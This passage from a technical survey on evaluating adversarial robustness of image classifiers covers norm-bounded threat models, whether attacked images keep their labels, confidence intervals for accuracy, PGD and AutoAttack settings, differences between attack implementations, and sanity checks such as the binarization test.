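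Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) drew such curves in *Adversarial Frontiers* for 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, with 1,000 images for each. They used minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest successful perturbation instead of the highest loss within a fixed bound. They covered ℓ0 (the number of values changed) and ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes) as well as ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For each norm, they chose a combination of attacks using 17 of the models and tested it on the other 13, allowing up to 12,000 passes through the network per image.

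At the usual ℓ2 bounds, the full-budget combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. Under ℓ∞, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five models, and AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.2 points more on average. The new methods therefore made little difference to the standard ℓ∞ figures for these models.

The ranking of the models was less stable. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten different bounds, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. At the usual ℓ2 bound, a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had 71.1% accuracy and one trained against three norms at once had 58.9%, but the second model was more accurate at larger bounds. Beyond the usual ℓ∞ bound, the researchers found only one such reversal, between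 two ImageNet models. Some of the movement at small bounds is expected, because the ranking at ε = 0 is by clean accuracy.

The choice of norm mattered more than the choice of ε. The figures below are for four of the CIFAR-10 models under the full-budget attacks.

| Norm used in training | ℓ1, bound 12 | ℓ2, bound 0.5 | ℓ∞, bound 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
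| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

To rank models without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area under an ideal curve, which takes the best result of any model on each image. A model's score therefore depends on which other models are in the pool. All the attacks rely on gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients would score too high. The area also includes perturbations so large that the image may no longer match its label.

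### Whether an attacked image keeps its label

Under robust accuracy, an answer is correct if it matches the label of the original image. Yang and colleagues gave a reason to think that a classifier could achieve 100% by this standard. They found that the closest two images of different classes in the CIFAR-10 training set were 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, or 54/255. If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest image is robust to perturbations smaller than r. Such a perturbation leaves the input within r of its original and more than r from every image of another class. For CIFAR-10, r is about 27/255, more than three times the usual bound.

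But the proof uses only the images in the dataset. An altered photograph of a cat can look like a dog without being close, pixel by pixel, to any photograph of a dog in CIFAR-10.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits to look like other digits while staying within the perturbation bound. They counted a success when more than 70% of human raters agreed on a new label. Their automated method succeeded on 21% of images at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4, while changes made by hand succeeded on 26% and 88%. One model was certified robust at ε = 0.4 on 87% of test images, yet it agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade examples. The certificate was valid, but it guaranteed that the model would keep giving the old label to images that now showed a different digit.

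For CIFAR-10, the main evidence comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best model had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so it misclassified 2,629 attacked images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled these images. The people were right on about 64% on average, and GPT-4 on 44%. Assuming that people would also recognise the 7,371 images the model got right, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%.

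An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of its four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the model, and in the rest no object was clear. Without the invalid images, the model's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

By this count, the original label still fits about 93% of the attacked images, so a target of 100% at 8/255 would reward a model for giving labels that people no longer agree with. Images that the label no longer fits explain only part of the gap, since 1,902 of the model's 2,629 errors were on valid images. The best model in Bunzel's collection, at 75.28%, is still far below the human estimate.

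The estimate is rough because it depends on three raters, all from the team, and on images from an attack on a single model. The 90% figure is also not people's robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network, and an attack targeting the raters might have fooled them more often. Fort later found two images on which a lecture audience agreed with the model's wrong answer after an attack within 8/255, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. Such cases therefore exist, but the audience chose from a short list of classes, and two images are too few to show how common they are.

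### How many images

Evaluators often attack only part of a test set to save computation, and the result then depends on which images they drew. For a measured accuracy p on N images, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/N)

At 60% accuracy, this interval is ±3.0 percentage points with 1,000 images, ±1.4 with the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses, and ±1.0 with 10,000. The attack's randomness adds far less uncertainty. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation of the accuracy was at most 0.018 points. The interval does not account for a weak attack, which can only make the measured accuracy too high.

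Suppose two models have 62% and 60% accuracy on the same 1,000 images. If an evaluator treats the results as independent, the difference is 2 ± 4.3 points and could easily be chance. But models tend to fail on the same difficult images, and images on which both succeed or both fail reveal nothing about which is better. A paired comparison therefore looks at the images on which the models disagree. If b images survive only on the first model and c only on the second, the difference is (b − c)/N, with a standard error of

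√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

With b = 40 and c = 20, the difference is 2 ± 1.5 points, which favours the first model. With b = 160 and c = 140, it is 2 ± 3.4 points, which is too uncertain to favour either model. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a reader can tell the cases apart only if the paper reports results for each image.

The same caution applies to rankings. Two of the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested both had 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so a few images could put either one ahead.

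### The dispute over norm bounds

Few real attackers have to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, tilt it or cover part of it. Carlini and colleagues themselves call the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited".

Norms are also a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise with the same ℓ2 norm as that change to the original photograph, and the bird was still visible. They also proved that constructing a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

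Dropping the norm altogether also has a drawback. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing attacks that have no norm bound, relies on human raters to check that people would overlook the changes, and it needs many raters to give a reliable answer.

Defenders of norm bounds reply that a fixed bound gives everyone the same well-defined quantity to test. Carlini and colleagues add that a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient. They note that these changes can be a realistic threat where an attacker submits a digital file directly, as with ad blockers and copyright filters.

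The reply is convincing for an attacker who can edit the file and knows the model well. It is weaker for one who can only hold a printed sign up to a camera and cannot control individual pixel values. It also depends on a bound small enough to preserve the label. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, a perturbation can change the correct label of many images, so a model that never changes its answer is wrong on those images.

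## Running the standard attacks

Once the claim specifies the images, the norm and the bound, an evaluator measures clean accuracy and then runs attacks that don't require knowing how the defence works, usually PGD followed by AutoAttack. Both take far less effort than designing an attack for a particular defence, and many published defences fail at this stage.

### The settings of PGD

An evaluator running PGD chooses the number of steps, the step size, the number of random restarts, the loss, and whether to aim at a particular wrong class. A bad choice makes the measured accuracy too high, and the output doesn't show the error.

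Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured how much the step size matters. They ran PGD on published defences with 100 steps, five random starts and the cross-entropy loss. The table gives the accuracy that four CIFAR-10 defences kept at ℓ∞ 8/255.

| Defence | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
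| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| A faster form of adversarial training | 44.5% | 45.6% | 48.8% |
| Adversarial training with "feature scattering" | 67.4% | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| Restricting the network's hidden layers | 17.0% | 13.8% | 4.4% |

Small steps worked better against the first two defences, and very large steps worked better against the other two. A step of 2ε is an odd choice because it moves every pixel value to one of its two limits, so the attack jumps between corners of the allowed region. Croce and Hein compare this to an informed random search. They suspect that it works better than small steps when a defence has made the gradient unreliable.

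Running an attack for more steps does not make up for a bad step size. In most of Croce and Hein's runs of 1,000 steps, the loss levelled off early and stayed below the values reached with other settings. The number of steps a paper reports is therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly the attack tested the model.

A random restart runs the attack again from another point in the allowed region, and the image counts as robust only if every run fails. If each run had a 20% chance of success and the runs were independent, at least one of five would succeed 67% of the time. Real runs tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is usually smaller.

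An untargeted attack tends to follow whichever wrong class is currently closest. An evaluator can instead run a targeted attack several times, each towards a different wrong class, and count any misclassification as a success, even if it isn't the target class. Croce and Hein did this with their own version of PGD, targeting the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Accuracy was lower than under the untargeted attack for 35 of 36 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It fell only from 46.0% to 44.3% for Mądry and colleagues' network, but from 48.4% to 35.9% for another defence. The comparison slightly favours the targeted attack, which had nine runs per image while the untargeted attack had five.

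The best split of a fixed amount of computation between restarts and targeted runs depends on the norm. Scionis and colleagues chose their combinations of attacks with an algorithm that allocated 12,000 passes where they improved the results most. Under ℓ∞, it allocated 8,700 passes to restarts and only 100 to targeted runs, compared with 4,000 and 4,700 under ℓ2.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that the result would not depend on such choices. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

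| Attack | Uses gradients | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | yes | one untargeted run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss | yes | nine targeted runs of 100 steps |
| FAB | yes | nine targeted runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | no | one run of up to 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD (APGD) differs from PGD in three ways: it adds momentum, adjusts its own step size, and returns to the best point found so far whenever it shortens its steps. With momentum, each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move:

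z = Π(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)))

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

Here η is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed region. If the gradient step would raise a pixel value by 4/255 but the previous move lowered it by 4/255, the value rises by only 2/255. This reduces the back-and-forth movement that large steps can cause.

The step size starts at 2ε. In a run of 100 steps, the attack reviews it after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and halves it in either of two cases:

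1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss. At the first review, this means 16 or fewer of 22.
2. The attack did not halve the step size at the last review, and it has not found a new highest loss since then.

The second rule detects an attack that is cycling, where the loss rises slightly over many steps and then drops back in one. After each halving, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss so far, so the early steps explore the whole allowed region and the later ones refine the best candidate. If every review halves the step size, it reaches ε/64 by step 93.

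The review points are fixed fractions of the total number of steps, so a longer run also explores for longer. In Croce and Hein's tests, longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but reached a higher final loss.

On 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, APGD with cross-entropy beat the best of six PGD variants on 32. Most of the exceptions were models on which the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. The average gain was modest, with 54.0% accuracy left under APGD and 54.8% under the best single PGD variant. APGD's main advantage is that it doesn't require tuning the step size for each model.

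### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The choice of loss made a larger difference. Averaged over the same 43 models, accuracy under APGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the difference between the best wrong logit and the true one, and 48.5% with a loss that Croce and Hein designed, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong-class logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

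In this formula, z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model classifies the input correctly and positive when it misclassifies it.

Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is the true one. A second network is identical except that it multiplies every logit by 100, so it makes the same predictions.

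| | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 500, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.867 | 1 |
| Derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the logits | −0.133, 0.117, 0.016 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Best wrong logit minus true logit | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −2/4 = −0.5 | −200/400 = −0.5 |

In the second network, the wrong classes' probabilities round to zero, as in the saturated networks described earlier, so cross-entropy gives PGD no direction to follow. The DLR loss has the same value for both networks on every image, so its gradient with respect to the image is also the same. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the DLR loss, because its numerator and denominator are both differences between logits.

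The plain logit difference also keeps a usable gradient here, but the gradient's size still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme enough rescaling could in principle mask it. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the plain logit difference was up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better.

In one CIFAR-10 defence, for example, nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and APGD with that loss lowered accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%. This made the defence look almost perfectly robust. With the targeted form of DLR, accuracy fell to 41.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant also made ordinary PGD far more effective.

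The targeted form replaces the largest wrong-class logit with the chosen class's logit, and z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. It therefore needs at least four classes, while the untargeted form needs at least three. Neither works on a two-class model such as the ballot reader described earlier.

### FAB and Square Attack

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack, a minimum-norm attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation.

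The attack treats the network as if it were linear around the current image. Under that approximation, the ℓ∞ distance to the point where wrong class t overtakes true class y is

(z_y − z_t) / (sum of the absolute values of ∇z_y − ∇z_t)

which is the linear-classifier calculation from earlier, solved for ε. If the true class leads by 0.6 and the absolute values add up to 30, the boundary is about 0.02 away, or 5.1/255. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies both parts of the fraction by 100 and changes nothing. FAB then repeats the following steps:

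1. Compute the approximate boundary at the current image.
2. Find the point on it nearest to the current image, and the point on it nearest to the original image.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, going slightly too far so as to cross the real boundary.
4. If the model now errs, record the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, then go a tenth of the way back towards the original image.

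FAB differs from DeepFool, an older attack, because steps 2 and 4 pull it towards the original image. DeepFool moves towards the nearest boundary and often ends further from the original than necessary. After the last round, FAB makes three quick attempts to find a closer misclassified image on the line between its best result and the original.

Since FAB returns a distance, one run gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every bound. AutoAttack counts the result as a success if the distance is at most ε. AutoAttack uses the targeted version of FAB because the untargeted one computes a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

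Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed a black-box attack that uses the model's class scores but no gradients. It picks a square at a random position in the image, shifts the colours in it as far as the bound allows, and queries the model. The loss is the true class's score minus the best other score, as *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) sets out. The attack keeps the change if it lowers this loss, and otherwise discards it and tries another square. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. According to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), the square shape suits the way convolutional filters process an image.

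Rounding the logits does not stop Square Attack, even though it leaves PGD with a gradient of zero. A large enough square still changes the rounded scores, and the attack only checks whether the margin went down. However, random search is a slow way to explore thousands of pixel values. Square Attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network only to 53.1%, while the gradient-based attacks reduced it to about 44%. But on MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine models that Croce and Hein tested.

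### Scoring each image by its worst result

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly without an attack and under every attack. In this invented example with ten images and three attacks, ✓ marks a correct classification.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
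| Attack A | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Attack C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 70% |
| All three | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 30% |

Only images 1, 2 and 9 survive all three attacks, so the robust accuracy is at most 30%. Reporting only the strongest attack would give 60%, and averaging the three would give 63%. Attack C is the only one that fools the model on image 8, even though it looks weakest. The rule also saves time, because an evaluator can drop an image as soon as one attack succeeds on it.

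The gap is rarely as wide in practice. The next table gives Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 defences at about 8/255. "Reported" is the robust accuracy in each defence's own paper.

| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
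| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| A new training loss, no adversarial training | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

Every attack except APGD with DLR failed badly on at least one of these models. FAB did not fool the k-Winners-Take-All network on a single image. APGD with cross-entropy left one network with 89.5% accuracy, while APGD with DLR left it with none. Across all the deterministic models in the study, APGD with DLR was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four attacks. Each of the other three fell 59 to 89 points behind on its worst model.

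### The 2020 re-evaluation

These five come from a test of more than 50 models, taken from 35 papers. Forty-nine of the models were deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer to the same input. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them. The median drop was 3.9 percentage points. Thirteen models lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

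Five models that lost more than 30 points ended at about 1% or below. They relied on a new training loss, on extra constraints on the network's internal representations, or on an ensemble of models trained to give different predictions. An MNIST defence had the largest drop, from 64.3% to 0%.

Models trained with some unconventional forms of adversarial training lost 23 to 40 points but kept accuracies of 27% to 37%. Their papers had claimed 57% to 69%, well above the 47% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for an older network, but under AutoAttack all of them were less robust than that network. Most models trained with more conventional adversarial training lost 2 to 6 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 models all used some variant of it, often with additional training data. The designers of the most robust MNIST model had instead trained it to obtain certificates.

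A drop of a point or so may not come from the attack, because some of the original papers used only part of the test set and Croce and Hein retrained a few models themselves. The sample also leaves out defences whose designers did not reply or could not supply a model. Neither problem can explain a fall from 64% to zero. Later accounts sometimes overstate the result. Talluri (2026), for example, writes in *AUTO-ART* that the reported robustness of most of the models was more than 10 points too high, but this was true of about a quarter of the deterministic ones.

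### One attack in several versions

Fixed settings help only if the code follows them, and several software libraries offer their own versions of the common attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks. It allowed each implementation at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and measured the smallest successful perturbation it found. A score of 100% means an attack did as well on every image as the best of the attacks tested.

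APGD got very different scores depending on where its code came from:

| Dataset and norm | Better version | Worse version | Difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 97.5% (original) | 77.5% (ART library) | one random start or five |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.9% (original) | 26% (ART library) | one random start or five |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97.0% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original) | DLR or cross-entropy |
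| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original) | DLR or cross-entropy |

Extra starts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the allowed passes. APGD works at a fixed bound, so the benchmark ran it at a series of bounds to find the smallest one at which it succeeded. With five starts at each bound, the ART version ran out of passes before trying the smaller ones. An evaluator who needs accuracy at only one bound and sets no limit on computation should see a much smaller difference.

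The ImageNet gap is harder to explain. The two versions used different losses by default, but this was also true on CIFAR-10, where their scores were similar.

Other differences were inefficiencies or mistakes. Some versions of FAB computed two gradients separately where one combined gradient would do, which doubled the number of backward passes. Three implementations crashed under certain conditions. Many attacks also return the last image they reached instead of the best one. If such an attack fools the model at step 40 but the model classifies the image correctly again at step 100, the evaluator wrongly counts the image as robust.

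In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that papers compare attacks on different models and with different measures, that libraries rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and that some attacks get far more computation than others. They advise auditing an attack's code before relying on it. When a paper says it used APGD, readers therefore also need to know the library and its version, the loss, and the number of starts and steps.

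The AttackBench results also support two of AutoAttack's design choices. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. No single attack reached 100%, so combining several should give a lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

### What AutoAttack was not designed for

AutoAttack comes close to the best known attacks on models with useful gradients. Scionis and colleagues scored it in a similar way to AttackBench on 30 models, most of them adversarially trained. It scored between 98.3% and 99.9% under ℓ∞, and between 93.7% and nearly 100% under ℓ2. It used up to 7,566 passes through the network, and an evaluator with more time cannot use it to get a tighter estimate without changing the attack. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, and adaptive attacks have later broken some defences that passed it.

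AutoAttack is not designed for three kinds of defence. The first is a model whose answers vary randomly, because the standard version was designed on the assumption that an image that fools the model once will do so again. Croce and Hein used a modified version for such models, in which APGD averages 20 gradients at each step and Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 queries. They mostly left out FAB, because the images it produces lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight random change in the model can undo them. The modified version lowered the reported accuracy in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven.

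AutoAttack is also designed only to cause a wrong label, not to evade a detector. If an evaluator runs it on the classifier alone and then passes the resulting inputs to the detector, a high detection rate shows only that the detector catches attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

A component that blocks gradients can disable three of the four attacks, leaving only Square Attack with its 5,000 queries. Even unblocked gradients can push an attack in a poor direction if one term of the loss dominates, a problem Talluri describes as "imbalanced gradients".

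k-Winners-Take-All shows how much a fixed attack can miss. AutoAttack left its network 18.5% accuracy, nearly all of the damage coming from Square Attack. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images. The adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues left a similar network with only 0.16%.

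## Checking that the attack itself worked

To tell a robust model from an attack that got stuck, evaluators run tests whose correct outcome they know in advance.

An attack's reported success rate can also be too high, as it was for the attack on the multi-resolution self-ensemble when the perturbations exceeded the bound. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) saved the images from the corrected attack to disk and used a separate script to test them against the original defence and data. The tests below are for the opposite fault, an attack that is too weak.

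### Five tests in order

The first test is whether more computation makes the attack succeed more often. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but a few cases have needed a million. Evaluators should also try at least ten random starting points. If the model's accuracy keeps falling with more steps or starting points, the search was incomplete and the reported accuracy is too high.

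Next, the evaluator raises ε. Accuracy should never go up, since a larger bound only gives the attacker more options. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace the image with a picture of another class, so accuracy must reach zero. Mahmood and colleagues found that Auto-PGD sometimes did worse with a larger bound on one of their ballot readers.

The evaluator compares PGD with the single-step FGSM, and the model should be more accurate under FGSM. According to Athalye and colleagues, if the model is less accurate under FGSM, PGD has probably become stuck at a local optimum.

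White-box attacks should also beat black-box ones, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the results image by image, even if the averages look right. There should be very few images on which only the black-box attack succeeds.

Finally, adding random noise to an image should not produce adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images.

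*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports what most of these tests look like on an adversarially trained model:

| Test | Accuracy | Sign of a faulty attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with 1 step, then 20 | 76.3%, 43.7% | the single step leaves lower accuracy |
| Transferred PGD, then white-box | 59.2%, 43.7% | the transferred attack leaves lower accuracy |
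| ε = 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 | 43.7%, 10.7%, 0.5%, 0% | accuracy rises at any point |
| ε = 255/255 | 0% | accuracy stays above zero |
| 100 random perturbations of each surviving image | no further errors | noise finds an adversarial example |

The last result is weak evidence, because 100 perturbations are far fewer than Carlini and colleagues recommend.

Some evaluators now publish a robustness figure only if the attack passes such tests. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), which evaluates a quantum attention model, makes no robustness claim for a result if any of four checks fails. All 50 results passed, but each check used only one example per training run and condition. One check, that the loss rises with ε, was certain to pass because the curve it examined carried over every perturbation found at a smaller bound. When PGD ran separately at each bound, the loss rose steadily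 in only 35 of 40 distinct cases.

### What a passed test leaves open

If an attack fails one of these tests, something is wrong with it, but a pass means only that the test did not detect one particular fault. For example, if PGD uses a bad step size, accuracy may stop falling, and doubling the number of steps will then change nothing. An attack can beat random noise and still be weak, because random noise rarely succeeds even against an undefended network. Attacks can also rank in the expected order when all of them are weak.

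Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their five warning signs might not cover all masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that still treated the absence of these signs as sufficient proof that a defence did not rely on masking. Their counterexample is parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal outputs and that passed all five tests in its original paper.

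Popovic and colleagues trained 16 noisy ResNets and vision transformers on ImageNet images and compared each with the same network without noise. All 16 were more accurate than their noise-free counterparts under ordinary PGD, but less accurate when the attack averaged its gradients over several random draws. At a perturbation size of 4/255, averaging reduced one noisy ResNet's accuracy from 60.6% to 44.5%, compared with 50.9% without noise. The noise had weakened the ordinary attack without making the model more robust.

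The tests can also miss imbalanced gradients, where one term of the loss dominates. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) shows this with label smoothing, a training method that replaces the target of 100% for the true class with a softer one. An otherwise undefended network trained this way kept 48.1% accuracy under FGSM and, as expected, less under PGD (10.9%). Its accuracy fell to zero under an attack that first worked separately on the true class's logit and the highest wrong-class logit.

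### Loss-surface plots

A plot of the loss around one image can help explain why an attack fails. The evaluator chooses two directions d₁ and d₂ and computes

L(x + α · d₁ + β · d₂, y)

for a grid of values of α and β. Zhang and colleagues point d₁ towards an adversarial example and choose d₂ at random, at right angles to it. The height of the surface is the loss, so an attack tries to climb.

PGD works well when the loss rises steadily. Where the loss is flat, the gradient gives PGD no direction to follow, and a separate local maximum can trap it before it reaches the adversarial example. If the loss surface is spiky, the gradient gives only the slope of the nearest spike.

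Zhang and colleagues drew three such plots for the multi-resolution self-ensemble, which adds random noise to its input. The first had very large spikes. When they used the same random draw for every prediction, the surface became much smoother, though it still had a local optimum that could trap an attack. When they instead averaged the loss over many draws, the surface was smooth on a large scale but still had small spikes. The randomness was therefore a major obstacle, and averaging gradients was a sensible remedy.

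A smooth loss plot is much weaker evidence than a spiky one. It covers only two of the 3,072 directions around a CIFAR-10 image, and a coarse grid can miss narrow spikes. The choice of direction matters too. In one example from *Imbalanced Gradients*, the loss was flat in the direction the attack followed and rose steeply in the opposite one.

### The binarization test

If every attack fails on an image, the tests above can't reveal whether an adversarial example exists. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, solved this problem by planting one. Their binarization test keeps the defended network but replaces its final layer, separately for each test image:

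1. Make random perturbed copies of the image, some well inside the allowed region and others at exactly distance ε.
2. Run the original and all the copies through the network up to the final layer, and record the values that would enter that layer.
3. Train a new final layer to assign the original and the inner copies to one class and the boundary copies to another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
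4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones. Otherwise, the test could miss an attack that fails because of very large logits.
5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on this two-class network.
6. Try about as many random perturbations as the attack made queries.

Every boundary copy is now an adversarial example within the bound, so an adequate attack should find one. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

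The random attack in step 6 measures how hard the test is. If random noise succeeds about as often as the real attack, a high score is little evidence that the real attack works. Adding inner copies or moving the dividing line between the classes closer to the boundary copies makes the test harder. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If no version gives a near-perfect score, the attack fails the test.

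A defence with a detector needs two versions of the test. In one, the detector accepts the planted examples, and the attack must find an input that changes the class without being rejected. In the other, the attack must find an input that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version but should not pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Stronger attacks had already broken 11 of the 13 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The result therefore shows how often the test detects a bad evaluation, not how common bad evaluations are.

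In one of the two new cases, the original attack scored 0.04. The code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack, so the model kept changing. Freezing these statistics and increasing PGD from 20 to 75 steps raised the score to 1.0 and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence used a detector that the original attack wasn't designed to evade. That attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions of the test. A new attack that was also designed to evade the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

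Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used an attack that pushed inputs away from the model's current prediction instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not detect this flaw because its two-class network starts with no mistakes. In the other, the random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Zhang and colleagues later applied the test to the multi-resolution self-ensemble's original evaluation and found that the evaluation passed on 60% of images.

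The binarization test can also distinguish a moderately good attack from a better one. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported CIFAR-10 accuracies in the expected order, with 27.2% under white-box PGD, 67.7% under FGSM and 76.4% under transferred PGD. When Zimmermann and colleagues attacked this defence, the original PGD attack left 32.32% accuracy, Auto-PGD left 8.16% and FAB left 0.71%. As they made the binarization test harder, the scores of the original PGD attack and Auto-PGD dropped, while FAB kept a perfect score.

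### Indicators of attack failure

The binarization test can show that an attack is too weak, but not why. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, defined six measurements that each point to a particular fault and a remedy:

| Indicator | Condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | use BPDA or avoid the numerical problem |
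| Unstable predictions | tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by at least 10% on average | average over random draws (EOT) |
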